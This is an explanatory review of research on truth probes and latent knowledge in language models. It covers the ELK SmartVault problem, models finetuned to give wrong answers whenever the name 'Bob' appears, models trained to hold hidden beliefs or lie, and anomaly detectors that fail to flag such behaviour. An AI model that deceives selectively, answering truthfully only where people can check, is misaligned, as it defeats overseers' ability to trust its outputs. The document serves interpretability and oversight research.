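# Whether probes recover what a language model knows when its answers are systematically wrong

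## What a probe reads, and what it means for a model to know what it does not say

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next word. It uses these probabilities to answer a question one word at a time. The answer may be false even when the model could get it right. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, give two reasons for this. Training on human writing can teach a model to repeat human misconceptions, and training on human ratings can teach it errors that the raters do not notice. They doubt that larger models will fix the problem, because the errors come from what training rewards, not from what the model can compute.

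Such errors are systematic. They follow a rule and recur on similar questions, so asking again does not expose them as it would a random error. One proposed remedy is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its answer. If that activity contains the correct answer, a probe might recover it. Researchers use the term latent knowledge for information that can be shown to be present in a model but that its answers do not express. A truth probe is meant to detect whether a statement is true, while a deception probe is meant to detect whether the model is deceiving someone.

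### Activations and linear probes

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network processes each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its results to a running state for every token, called the residual stream. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the final vector at the last token.

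Information moves only forward through the text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use the sentence "The earth is round". The vector at "The" contains nothing about roundness because it receives nothing from later words. The vector at "round" draws on the whole sentence, so it is a sensible place to look for the model's judgement about the sentence, if the model stores one. Researchers therefore often record the vector at one late token and one layer, and give the probe only that vector, not the text.

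Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the vector by a weight, add up the products and a constant, and pass the sum through a function, the sigmoid, that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the activation vector, *w* the list of weights, *b* the constant, and *p* the probe's probability that the statement is true. To train the probe, the researcher runs statements with known truth values through the model and adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* matches the labels as closely as possible. The model stays unchanged. One can picture *w* as a direction in the space of activations, with the probe measuring how far *h* lies along it.

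Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. Difference-in-means is simpler. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and uses the difference as *w*. If activations had only two numbers, and the true statements averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), then *w* would be (2, 0) and the second number would not affect the probe's output. These methods are deliberately simple because a large, flexible classifier could work out much of the answer itself, whereas the success of a linear one suggests that the information was easy to extract from the activations.

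Some probes use a contrast pair, which is two copies of a question that differ only in the answer at the end, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The vectors for the two copies differ both because the last words differ and because one text is true and the other false. To reduce the effect of wording, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" copy and the average "No" vector from every "No" copy. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, join the two vectors of a pair end to end and train logistic regression on the result. Pairs also allow training without labels, as in contrast-consistent search, because exactly one member of each pair must be true.

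### Scoring a probe

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true item above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. If the true statements scored 0.9 and 0.8 and the false ones 0.3 and 0.1, the AUROC would be 1. If the true and false statements then swapped scores, it would be 0. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

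An AUROC of 0 means that the probe separates true from false perfectly but with the sign reversed, which is very different from having no information. This matters for systematic errors, where a common check uses only questions where the truth and the model's expected answer differ. On these questions, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe follows the truth, and 0 means that it follows the wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues interpret their results this way for models they finetuned to make errors whenever the name Bob appears in the prompt.

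AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If two true statements score 0.99 and 0.98 and two false ones score 0.97 and 0.96, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would classify all four as true.

### The elicitation problem

The standard statement of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center. It describes an imaginary AI system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The system's core is a predictor that takes camera images and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve the actions if the outcome looks good. But many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video would still look fine. The predictor could hardly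 have forecast that video correctly unless its computation had taken the tampering into account.

The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will still answer correctly in harder ones.

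Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports its location. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. In the training scenes that person is always right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is when a reporter is needed. If the human labels contain mistakes, the simulator has a lower training loss than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

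Better labels rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues consider having a human operate the vault, plan tricks that would fool other people, and label the outcomes knowing what the tricks were. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would then do badly in training. A reporter that simulates an extremely thorough human, who checks for every trick a human operator could devise, would still do well, but it would miss an attack that relies on physics unknown to people. Under this worst-case reasoning, one plausible bad reporter is enough to reject a training method. The argument does not show that training would produce the bad reporter, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether it would. Probing experiments can give evidence on this, since a truth probe is a very simple reporter with labels from questions that people can check.

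### Three causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose that a model answers "Sydney" whenever someone asks for the capital of Australia. The error looks the same from outside whatever produced it.

A model may represent Canberra as Australia's capital and still answer "Sydney", because training rewarded that answer or because something in the prompt led to it. With a perfect probe of the model's knowledge, a user could recover "Canberra" and correct the answer. Burns and colleagues produced a mild version of this error by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most of their models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell by 9.5 percentage points, while that of a probe on its activations did not fall.

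The model may instead represent Sydney as the capital, in which case it would presumably also put the Australian parliament there. "Belief" here means what a model represents as true and reasons from, and doesn't imply that the model has a mind. A perfect probe would report Sydney, which is correct about the model's belief but wrong about Australia. Christiano and colleagues accept the same limit for their direct translator, which also answers wrongly when the AI's own belief is false.

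Finally, the model may never have learned which city is the capital, and may produce "Sydney" because the name appears so often near "Australia". A perfect probe would then find no view about the capital. A probe that gives a confident answer in this case must be reading something else, such as how famous a city is.

A probe can correct a model's wrong answer only if the model represents the truth internally. If the model represents the wrong answer as true, an accurate probe will repeat the error, and if the model lacks the information, the probe has nothing to recover.

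A probe can also give correct answers that the model does not believe. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose only source on share prices is an uncle who is always wrong. By reversing everything the uncle predicts, the forecaster gets every price movement right, but the forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs. Similarly, a probe trained with correct labels on questions where a model reliably believes the opposite could learn to reverse that belief. The probe's accuracy would then not be evidence that the model knew the correct answers.

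Telling these situations apart requires evidence about the model's beliefs that does not come from the probe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs. Cooney verified these beliefs in the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Detectors that read activations did far worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. A judge that read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though partly because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in written reasoning.

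### What would make a representation a belief

We can infer people's beliefs from their bets and actions, but a language model has no use for winnings and does little except output text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore propose examining the model's internal representation and assessing the degree to which it meets each of four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

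**Accuracy** requires that a probe's readings be mostly right on questions where people know the answers and the model ought to have true beliefs. The reason is that true beliefs should explain some of the model's success. Similarly, someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language would start with remarks about the weather rather than opinions on monetary policy.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Training statements need labels that nobody disputes, and among undisputed statements the true ones also tend to be widely believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to scientists, so a probe could have learned any of these properties instead. In a 2023 paper, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probing method, which uses small neural networks as probes, on Meta's LLaMA 30b. Depending on the layer, probes trained on subjects such as animals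 and cities were right on 81 to 83% of statements of scientific fact. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right on only 37 to 41%, where guessing would give about 50%. One would expect this result if the probes responded to the familiar claim regardless of the "not". Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated statements only to between 53 and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concede that more negations would probably improve the probes, but their more basic objection is that other properties would still coincide with truth.

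**Coherence** requires a probe's readings to be consistent with logic and meaning. A statement and its negation should not both come out true, and rewording a statement should not change the result. The research group EleutherAI has tried building the second requirement, called paraphrase invariance, into a probe. But other properties are just as coherent as truth. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not add up to 1, as they do for truth.

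**Uniformity** requires that one way of reading the activations work across subjects. A direction that means "true" for sentences about cities and "false" for sentences about numbers fails this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction of truth can differ between affirmative and negative sentences about the same cities. The standard matters most for models that err systematically, because a researcher has to establish the reading on questions where the model's beliefs are probably true and then apply it to questions where its answers are suspect. The reading will fail on those questions if the model encodes truth differently for them.

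In the preprint *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many of the eight published probes they tried failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came under the same character's prompt. The doubt from 2023 about whether probes find beliefs therefore still stands, although this test concerns role-play and does not by itself show that the truth is absent from the activations.

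**Use** requires that the model draw on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and observing the output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then shifting the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. The result is not always so easy to predict, because output depends on more than belief. True beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two will give different answers.

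### Decodable information and information in use

Information is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. The model uses that information if changing it in the activations would change what the model does. An ordinary probing experiment tests only whether information is decodable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

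*What do your logits know?* (2026) surveys probing work that found more information in the residual stream than the next-word predictions revealed, including correct answers to questions the model got wrong. But a probe may identify a property indirectly. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe for grammatical category may rely mainly on which word is present, since particular words usually belong to particular categories.

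How accurately a probe reads information from a model's activations does not always show whether the model uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision models that count objects in images. It uses patching, which replaces activations in one run with activations from another to see whether the output changes. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the vectors for the objects, but patching those vectors no longer affected the prediction. In middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but patching flipped the prediction.

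The preprint *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines this issue in a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. It breaks the probe down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate components. The features that mattered most to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that mattered most to the model's behaviour. Removing features that both relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Removing the probe-only features did disturb the probe's readings. This is one probe on one model, but it shows that a working truth probe can rely heavily on features the model hardly uses.

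A probe that stays accurate on new questions is useful to someone who only wants correct answers, even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. Claiming that the model knows the answer requires more than accuracy. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but one of their informal signs of it is a feature of the computation that correlates robustly with the fact in question and lowers the model's loss because of that correlation. Such a feature may also be a more reliable guide to the truth than one that merely happens to correlate with it, because training tends to preserve a correlation that the model's performance depends on.

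Systematic errors make it harder to test whether a model uses its representation of the truth. A model that deceives selectively has to use the truth to avoid stating it. But a model that follows a crude rule, such as answering "no" whenever a certain word appears in the question, can answer without using the truth when the rule applies, even if its activations still contain the correct answer. Intervening on the representation then would not change the model's answer. The same representation might still determine its answers when the rule doesn't apply, so a fair test has to include those cases too.

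## Models trained to give wrong answers on cue

Mallen and colleagues built a set of language models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follow a fixed, unreliable rule when it contains "Bob". They call these models quirky. Because they wrote the rules, they know the correct answer to every question, the answer the model should give under "Bob", and whether the two differ.

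The quirky models stand in for a model that could answer truthfully but whose training rewarded something else. It might have learned from unreliable human raters, or learned to sell a product. Like the reporter in the SmartVault, a truth probe for such a model has to work on questions that are too hard for people to label. It also has to carry over from truthful answers to untruthful ones, because the model is more likely to be truthful where people can check its answers. A probe that is no more accurate than the raters or the model can still be useful if it makes its mistakes on different questions.

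### The datasets and the models

All 12 datasets consist of questions with two possible answers. Every question has a correct label, a label that follows Bob's rule, and a difficulty score. The easiest quarter of each dataset counts as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

| Dataset | Question | What Bob's answer depends on | What makes a question hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's most populous city | Small population |
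| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is above zero | Small population |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries | Small population |
| SciQ | Is this the answer to a science question? | Whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage | High average loss of the Pythia models |
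| Sentiment | Is this product review positive? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words | High average loss of the Pythia models |
| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" | High average loss of the Pythia models |
| Authors | Did this author write this book? | Whether the author's first name is right | Few ratings on the website Goodreads |
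| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition, squaring | Is this result correct? | Whether it is the true result with the first digit raised by one | Large numbers |

For example, 371 + 214 is 585, but Bob's rule raises the first digit by one, so he accepts 685. If the prompt states that the sum is 585, the right answer under Alice is "True" and the trained answer under Bob is "False". If it states that the sum is 685, the answers are reversed. If it states that the sum is 583, both personas reject it. Bob's labels are therefore not always the opposite of the correct labels, so a probe can't recover the truth by inverting Bob's answers.

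The base models were Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and six models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Mallen and colleagues finetuned each of the eight on each dataset separately, which gave 96 quirky models. Unless they say otherwise, they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. They used rank 8, which allows only a small change to the model.

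### Where a model could keep two answers

Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses about how a model might represent what Alice and Bob know. The hypotheses draw on the view that a language model is a collection of simulated characters, or personas, and that the prompt brings out one of them.

In the pessimistic case, knowledge is context-dependent, and the activations contain only the view of the persona in the prompt. The model might have a single feature meaning "the person in this prompt would call this true". A probe that learned to detect that feature on Alice's prompts would output Bob's answer on Bob's prompts, and so would classify 685 as correct. Alternatively, each persona might have a separate feature that is inactive when the persona is absent, so a probe trained on Alice's prompts would detect no signal on Bob's.

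If knowledge is context-independent, the model represents both personas' answers whichever name is in the prompt, and the name only affects which answer determines the output. A probe trained on prompts containing Alice's name could then still read her answer when the model is about to give Bob's.

Under the remaining hypothesis, called the chameleon, the model represents one view in every context, either the truth or the view of some typical persona, and adjusts its output to fit the prompt. This might happen because a small number of personas account for much of the knowledge in the pretraining text. This hypothesis also predicts that a probe could read the truth in Bob's contexts, but it gives no reason to expect that a probe could read Bob's view in Alice's. The three hypotheses don't cover every possibility, since a model could store knowledge redundantly or mix these arrangements.

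### Carrying a probe from Alice to Bob

In the basic experiment, a probe learns to predict Alice's labels from activations under Alice, and is then tested on activations under Bob without further training. Most datasets supplied 4,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions. Under Alice, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the training does not determine which of the two the probe will predict under Bob. Mallen and colleagues therefore scored the probes on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, such as whether the sum above is 585 or 685. On these questions, an AUROC near 0 means that the probe switched to Bob's answers.

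A harder version trains the probe only on Alice's easy questions and tests it on Bob's hard ones. This is closest to how someone would use a probe in practice because it combines both difficulties.

Each probe reads one layer, so the experimenter has to choose a layer without looking at the correct answers under Bob. Mallen and colleagues take the earliest informative layer. A layer *l* counts as informative if its probe, tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, satisfies

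AUROC(*l*) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

where AUROC_max is the best such score at any layer. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, the right-hand side is 0.38, and the rule picks the first layer that scores at least 0.88. The rule uses only data that a user would have. However, part of the reason for proposing it was that middle layers had generalised better than late ones in these same experiments, so the reported results are not an independent test of the rule.

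To summarise how much of the truth a probe recovered, they use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (AUROC − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained with correct labels on the final layer under Alice. The floor is the score of a probe trained with Bob's labels on the final layer under Bob, and shows how well someone would score by believing Bob. A PGR of 0 means that the transferred probe matches the floor, and 1 means that it matches the ceiling. For Bob's hard questions, the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling was 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, which closes 76% of the gap when calculated from these rounded figures. The published value is 75%.

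### How much the probes recovered

Mallen and colleagues tried seven kinds of linear probe. The best, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap when it was transferred from Alice to Bob on questions of all difficulties.

| Probe | Training labels | PGR, Alice to Bob | PGR, Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 0.89 | 0.75 |
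| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | Yes | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Difference-in-means | Yes | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | No | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Contrastive representation clustering (CRC) | No | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Linear discriminant analysis uses the spread of each class's activations as well as their average. CCS searches for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about 1. CRC computes the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and takes the direction along which those differences vary most.

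The probes on contrast pairs are not strictly comparable with probes that read a single vector. They read the activations at the appended answer, a position that the finetuning did not cover. Their good results show that what the model learned in finetuning carried over to that position. These probes also require the user to write out both answers.

PGR fell by between 7 and 14 points for every method in the move to hard questions. It fell least for difference-in-means, which also did better than the other linear classifiers when training and testing were both under Alice and only the difficulty changed. Recovery on Bob's hard questions was higher for more capable base models, though the largest had only 12 billion parameters.

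Mallen and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction, from Bob to Alice. Probes trained on Bob's labels in prompts with Bob did not switch to the model's correct output when applied to prompts with Alice. This fits context-independent knowledge better than the chameleon hypothesis, because a trace of Bob's view seems to be available even when Alice is answering. The result is not conclusive, and they propose intervening on Alice's representation in prompts with Bob as a more direct test.

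The transfer would be less interesting if changing the name simply reversed the probe's answers. Such a probe would be wrong about both personas on questions where the two give the same answer. In a check for this, logistic regression probes from the two settings agreed on 75% of those questions.

Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random directions in activation space and used Alice's easy questions only to decide which end of each direction meant "true". A slight majority of these directions generalised in the context-independent way. Information about the correct answer was evidently spread over much of the activation space, so transferring in the right direction was fairly easy. A good probe stands out here by how accurately it ranks Bob's questions.

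### What the averages hide

PGR is a ratio, and it becomes meaningless when the floor and ceiling are close together. This happened in the authors and capitals datasets, where the models had trouble learning Bob's errors. For authors, the floor and ceiling were both 0.64 on hard questions, and the PGR ranged from 5.38 for difference-in-means to −19.47 for CRC. For capitals, they were 0.89 and 0.93, and the method that did best overall had a PGR of −1.03. These figures imply a respectable AUROC of about 0.85. To limit the effect of such cases, Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs before computing the ratio, so the overall 75% does not include these extreme values.

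The ratio can mislead in less obvious cases too. On SciQ, the best overall method recovered only 40% of the gap, but its AUROC was still about 0.89 because the gap ran from 0.86 to 0.94. On squaring, the same method had a PGR of 0.75 but an AUROC of only about 0.68. The ceiling there was 0.82, and the floor was 0.26 because Bob rejects many correct results and accepts wrong ones. A probe that guessed at random on squaring would score 0.5 and so recover 43% of the gap. The overall average does not have this problem, since its floor is close to 0.5, but the PGR on a single arithmetic dataset is not a measure of how reliably a probe finds the truth.

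### Why the layer matters

Probes on the middle layers usually still classified statements correctly when the name changed to Bob. Probes on later layers were less predictable, and some followed the model's output instead. A likely reason is that the late layers have to prepare the next word. Under Alice, a direction that encodes the upcoming answer separates true statements from false ones very well, so a probe can score highly by learning it. Under Bob, the same direction encodes Bob's answer. The middle layers come before much of this preparation, so a probe there has to rely on something the model computes earlier.

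The correct answer can still be decoded from the late layers, however. Mallen and colleagues trained another probe on the final layer under Bob, using the correct labels for Bob's prompts. On held-out questions it reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 under Alice, or a PGR of 0.984. Inverting Bob's answers would not fully explain this. On squaring, for instance, reversing the floor probe would give 0.74, still short of the ceiling of 0.82. So when a late-layer probe trained on Alice's prompts goes wrong under Bob, it does so because it uses the wrong direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the same pattern with depth in models that learned to lie to a rival. Probes trained on honest prompts ranked statements correctly in earlier layers and in reverse in later ones.

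The experiment with correct labels shows only that the information is present in the model. A user who already had correct labels for the questions the model gets wrong would hardly need the probe. The transfer results are therefore the ones relevant to practical use, and they depend on choosing a suitable layer.

The two label-free methods, CCS and CRC, were less sensitive to this choice. Their probes rarely switched to Bob's answers at any layer, and a probe's score on Alice's easy questions predicted its performance under Bob well. Supervised probes that scored high under Alice, by contrast, could transfer well or badly. However, CCS and CRC probes had comparatively low scores under Alice.

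CCS and CRC don't need labels, so they can be trained on questions where nobody knows the answer. Mallen and colleagues tested whether this helps by fitting both methods on all the data, including Bob's hard questions. The PGR of CCS fell from 0.54 to 0.15 and that of CRC from 0.54 to 0.36, even though they used correct labels only to give the methods the right sign. They conclude that these methods are useful because they tend towards directions that don't depend on context, and that doing without labels brings no direct benefit. A supervised method with the same tendency might do better than either.

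### Changes to the wording and the finetuning

In the main experiments, all the prompts in a dataset had the same form. To test whether the probes depended on this uniformity, Mallen and colleagues finetuned Mistral 7B on prompts with at least ten different styles and sentence structures. The average PGR on Bob's hard questions fell from 0.63 to 0.41, although the model itself answered about as well as before.

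Nearly all of this drop comes from the label-free probes. The average of the five supervised methods fell only from 0.76 to 0.74, while CCS fell from 0.67 to −0.01 and CRC from 0.59 to 0.06. A third set of prompts kept the varied material but put it in a standard frame ending with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" This raised CCS to 0.52 and CRC to 0.64, but the supervised average fell to 0.65. These figures are for a single base model, but they suggest that probes trained with labels still work when the wording varies, and that label-free methods need texts that differ only in whether they are true.

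Full finetuning, which can change every weight, gave a slightly lower average PGR than LoRA, 0.53 compared with 0.56. This comparison left out the largest Pythia model because of the cost. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell from 0.76 to 0.69 and ordinary difference-in-means from 0.68 to 0.57, while CCS improved slightly. The main result therefore does not depend on limiting how much finetuning can change the model. But finetuning on one narrow dataset is still a mild intervention compared with the training that produces a commercial chatbot.

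### Whether the directions affect the model's answers

The probes so far show that the correct answer is decodable under Bob. To find out whether the model uses the directions they found, Mallen and colleagues changed the activations at one layer by reflecting them:

*h*′ = *h* − 2⟨*h* − *μ*, *w*⟩*w*

Here *μ* is the average activation in the probe's training set, and *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The quantity in angle brackets is the activation's distance from the average along *w*. Subtracting it twice moves the activation the same distance to the other side of the average and leaves it unchanged in every perpendicular direction. If the model relies on *w* for its answer, this reflection should tend to reverse the answer. Each intervention was run on 300 examples, and the model's output under Bob was compared with Bob's labels.

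Reflecting along the difference-in-means direction affected the answers much more than reflecting along the directions from logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis. This agrees with an earlier proof by co-author Nora Belrose that difference-in-means is, in a certain sense, the best choice for such edits in the worst case. The result may also help explain why difference-in-means transfers well despite its modest scores under Alice, since features that a model relies on may be more dependable in new conditions.

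In early layers, reflection along any of the directions made the model's answers no better than guesses, probably because it produced activations unlike any the model normally computes. The effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where difference-in-means transferred best. Mallen and colleagues suggest that errors from the edit may build up over the remaining layers and obscure the effect. They may be right, but there is still little evidence that the model uses these directions at the layers where the probes recover the truth. The comparison with Bob's labels also does not show whether the model uses them under Alice.

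### Detecting that Bob is answering

A user might settle for knowing when to distrust the model, without learning the right answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the diamond in the vault and considers how to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection records the model's internal activity on cases people trust and flags cases where the activity looks different. It needs no examples of untrustworthy behaviour and makes no assumption about what triggers that behaviour.

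Mallen and colleagues built a simple detector on top of their probes. For each question, they collected the outputs of the probes at all layers into one list of numbers, *x*. From Alice's easy questions they computed the average list *μ* and the matrix Σ that describes how the numbers vary together. The anomaly score of a new question is its Mahalanobis distance,

√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

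which measures how far the list is from the average, counting a deviation for more if it is in a direction where trusted examples rarely vary. They then tested whether this score could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. With the best probes the average AUROC was about 0.95. It was close to 1 on almost all the datasets where the models had clearly learned to behave differently under the two names.

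The two groups of prompts behind this result always differ in a name. EleutherAI's *mad research update*, a follow-up from the same group, points out that a detector could score perfectly just by detecting "Alice" or "Bob" in the prompt. EleutherAI therefore created one set of names that behave like Alice and another that behave like Bob, and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted data. The original detector did significantly worse, although the group had expected it to be relatively unaffected because a good truth probe should ignore the particular name. Among the alternatives tried on Mistral 7B, the best detector that judged each question as it arrived averaged 0.87, and the best one that could first examine the whole unlabelled test set averaged 0.94.

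*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) extended this work to Llama 3.1 8B, using 16 names of each kind. The arithmetic datasets remained easy, and at least one detector reached an AUROC of 1.000 on every one. The results on Llama were poor outside arithmetic. On the population dataset, for example, the best detector scored 0.58 on Llama and 0.99 on Mistral. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

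Weak quirks explain some of this. Johnston and colleagues excluded a few models that began to overfit before they learned to treat the names differently. But Llama did learn to treat the two kinds of name differently on the population and sentiment datasets, and the detectors still did badly there. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the Llama models "unambiguously quirky" on the datasets that were hard for the detectors, and takes this as evidence that a model can acquire important abnormal behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. The group has since given the work lower priority.

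Both follow-ups found that the detectors did well where the average activations under Alice's names and Bob's names were far apart. The detectors also flagged Bob almost as well when he was right. For the best detector on Mistral, Johnston and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.96 where they disagree. In principle an anomaly detector should do this, because Bob's method is unreliable even when it produces a correct answer. But a high score is then weak evidence that a particular answer is false, and it doesn't show that the detector responds to Bob's method instead of his name.

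### How far the result carries

The transfer from Alice to Bob avoids this weakness, because a probe that only detected the name would give all of Bob's questions similar scores and could not rank the true ones above the false ones. The result is good evidence that these models represent correct answers in prompts where they give wrong ones. How well the result generalizes to other models depends on several features of the experiment's design.

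Most importantly, the finetuning taught correct answers along with wrong ones. Under Alice, the model was trained to answer the same kinds of questions correctly, including hard ones. Training therefore kept reinforcing computation of the truth, in a form suited to the same yes/no format that the probes read. Johnston and colleagues often saw their models learn to answer correctly first and make the errors for Bob's names later. If a model learns Bob's behaviour late, soon after learning to answer correctly, the correct answer probably remains readily available inside the model. A model that is only ever rewarded for false answers to certain questions could in time stop computing the truth for them.

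In some datasets the wrong rule depends on the truth. To accept 685 for 371 + 214, a model needs to work out all or most of the real sum, 585. The arithmetic prompts also put the name of the person answering after the equation. Information moves only forward through the text, so the model's activations on the equation must be the same for Alice and Bob. Some trace of the truth is therefore likely to reach the end of the prompt.

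The other datasets suggest that these two features do not make the whole result trivial. In the hemisphere, sentiment and NLI prompts, the name comes first, and Bob's rule can be followed without knowing the correct answer. His hemisphere rule uses a city's longitude, which doesn't determine its hemisphere, and his NLI rule looks for the word "not", which requires no understanding of what one sentence implies about another. The models apparently still computed the truth when the task did not require it, because the best probe recovered 92%, 92% and 86% of the gap on Bob's hard questions in these datasets, at least as much as in most of the arithmetic ones.

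A real model's errors seldom come with a cue as clear as Bob's name. Anyone who knew about the cue could also replace "Bob" with "Alice" and read the correct answer from the output without a probe. Probes would be most valuable where nobody knows what triggers the errors. Mallen and colleagues recommend testing more natural cases, such as models trained on human preferences, where nothing obvious in the prompt indicates whether a label is reliable.

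*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a related test without finetuning. It gives Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct true and false statements after a prompt to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects a false statement. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth transferred to the other four but did poorly on this test, while a probe trained on all the domains did well. By contrast, probes transferred well in the quirky models, possibly because those models had learned the correct answers to the same kind of question in the same format, which may have produced a direction for truth that transferred more easily.

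No study has yet dependably replicated the transfer itself. Both EleutherAI and Johnston and colleagues retrained the quirky models, but they tested anomaly detectors, which are meant to identify the persona. *MechELK*, a preprint by Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), claims to recover the right answer in 83% to 87% of cases on a "Quirky LM" dataset. It describes this dataset as 1,200 factual questions, which does not match the original study's 12 datasets, and it attributes contrast-consistent search to Mallen and colleagues instead of Burns and colleagues, who introduced it. These errors make it unclear what the figures measure.

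Mallen and colleagues doubt that context-independent knowledge extends to every persona. The residual stream has limited room, and it is implausible that a model represents what Jennifer Aniston would think in most of the texts it reads. Their finetuning covered only two personas and one subject at a time, so little else needed space alongside the two views. The truth may be an exception because it is useful in so many contexts, but an experiment in which Alice always tells the truth cannot distinguish a representation of truth from a well-practised representation of what Alice would say.

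Every quirky model is trained to answer correctly under one of the two names, and all the supervised probes learn from activations on those prompts. A model might instead use a single method in every context, one that gives correct answers where people can check them and wrong answers elsewhere. Mallen and colleagues mention a deceptive model as an example and leave the case to future work. Such a model would offer no separate truthful context to learn from, and a probe trained on the questions people can check might learn to predict the method's output rather than the correct answer.

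## Why a probe trained on honest answers is ambiguous

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on prompts where a model answers truthfully, such as the prompts with Alice. She labels each prompt 1 if the correct answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A second researcher wants to predict what the model is supposed to say, and labels the same prompts 1 if the expected answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The expected answer is always correct in these prompts, so both researchers use the same labels. Logistic regression uses only the activations and the labels, so both researchers also get the same weights. We therefore can't tell from the training data whether the probe tracks the correct answer or the expected one.

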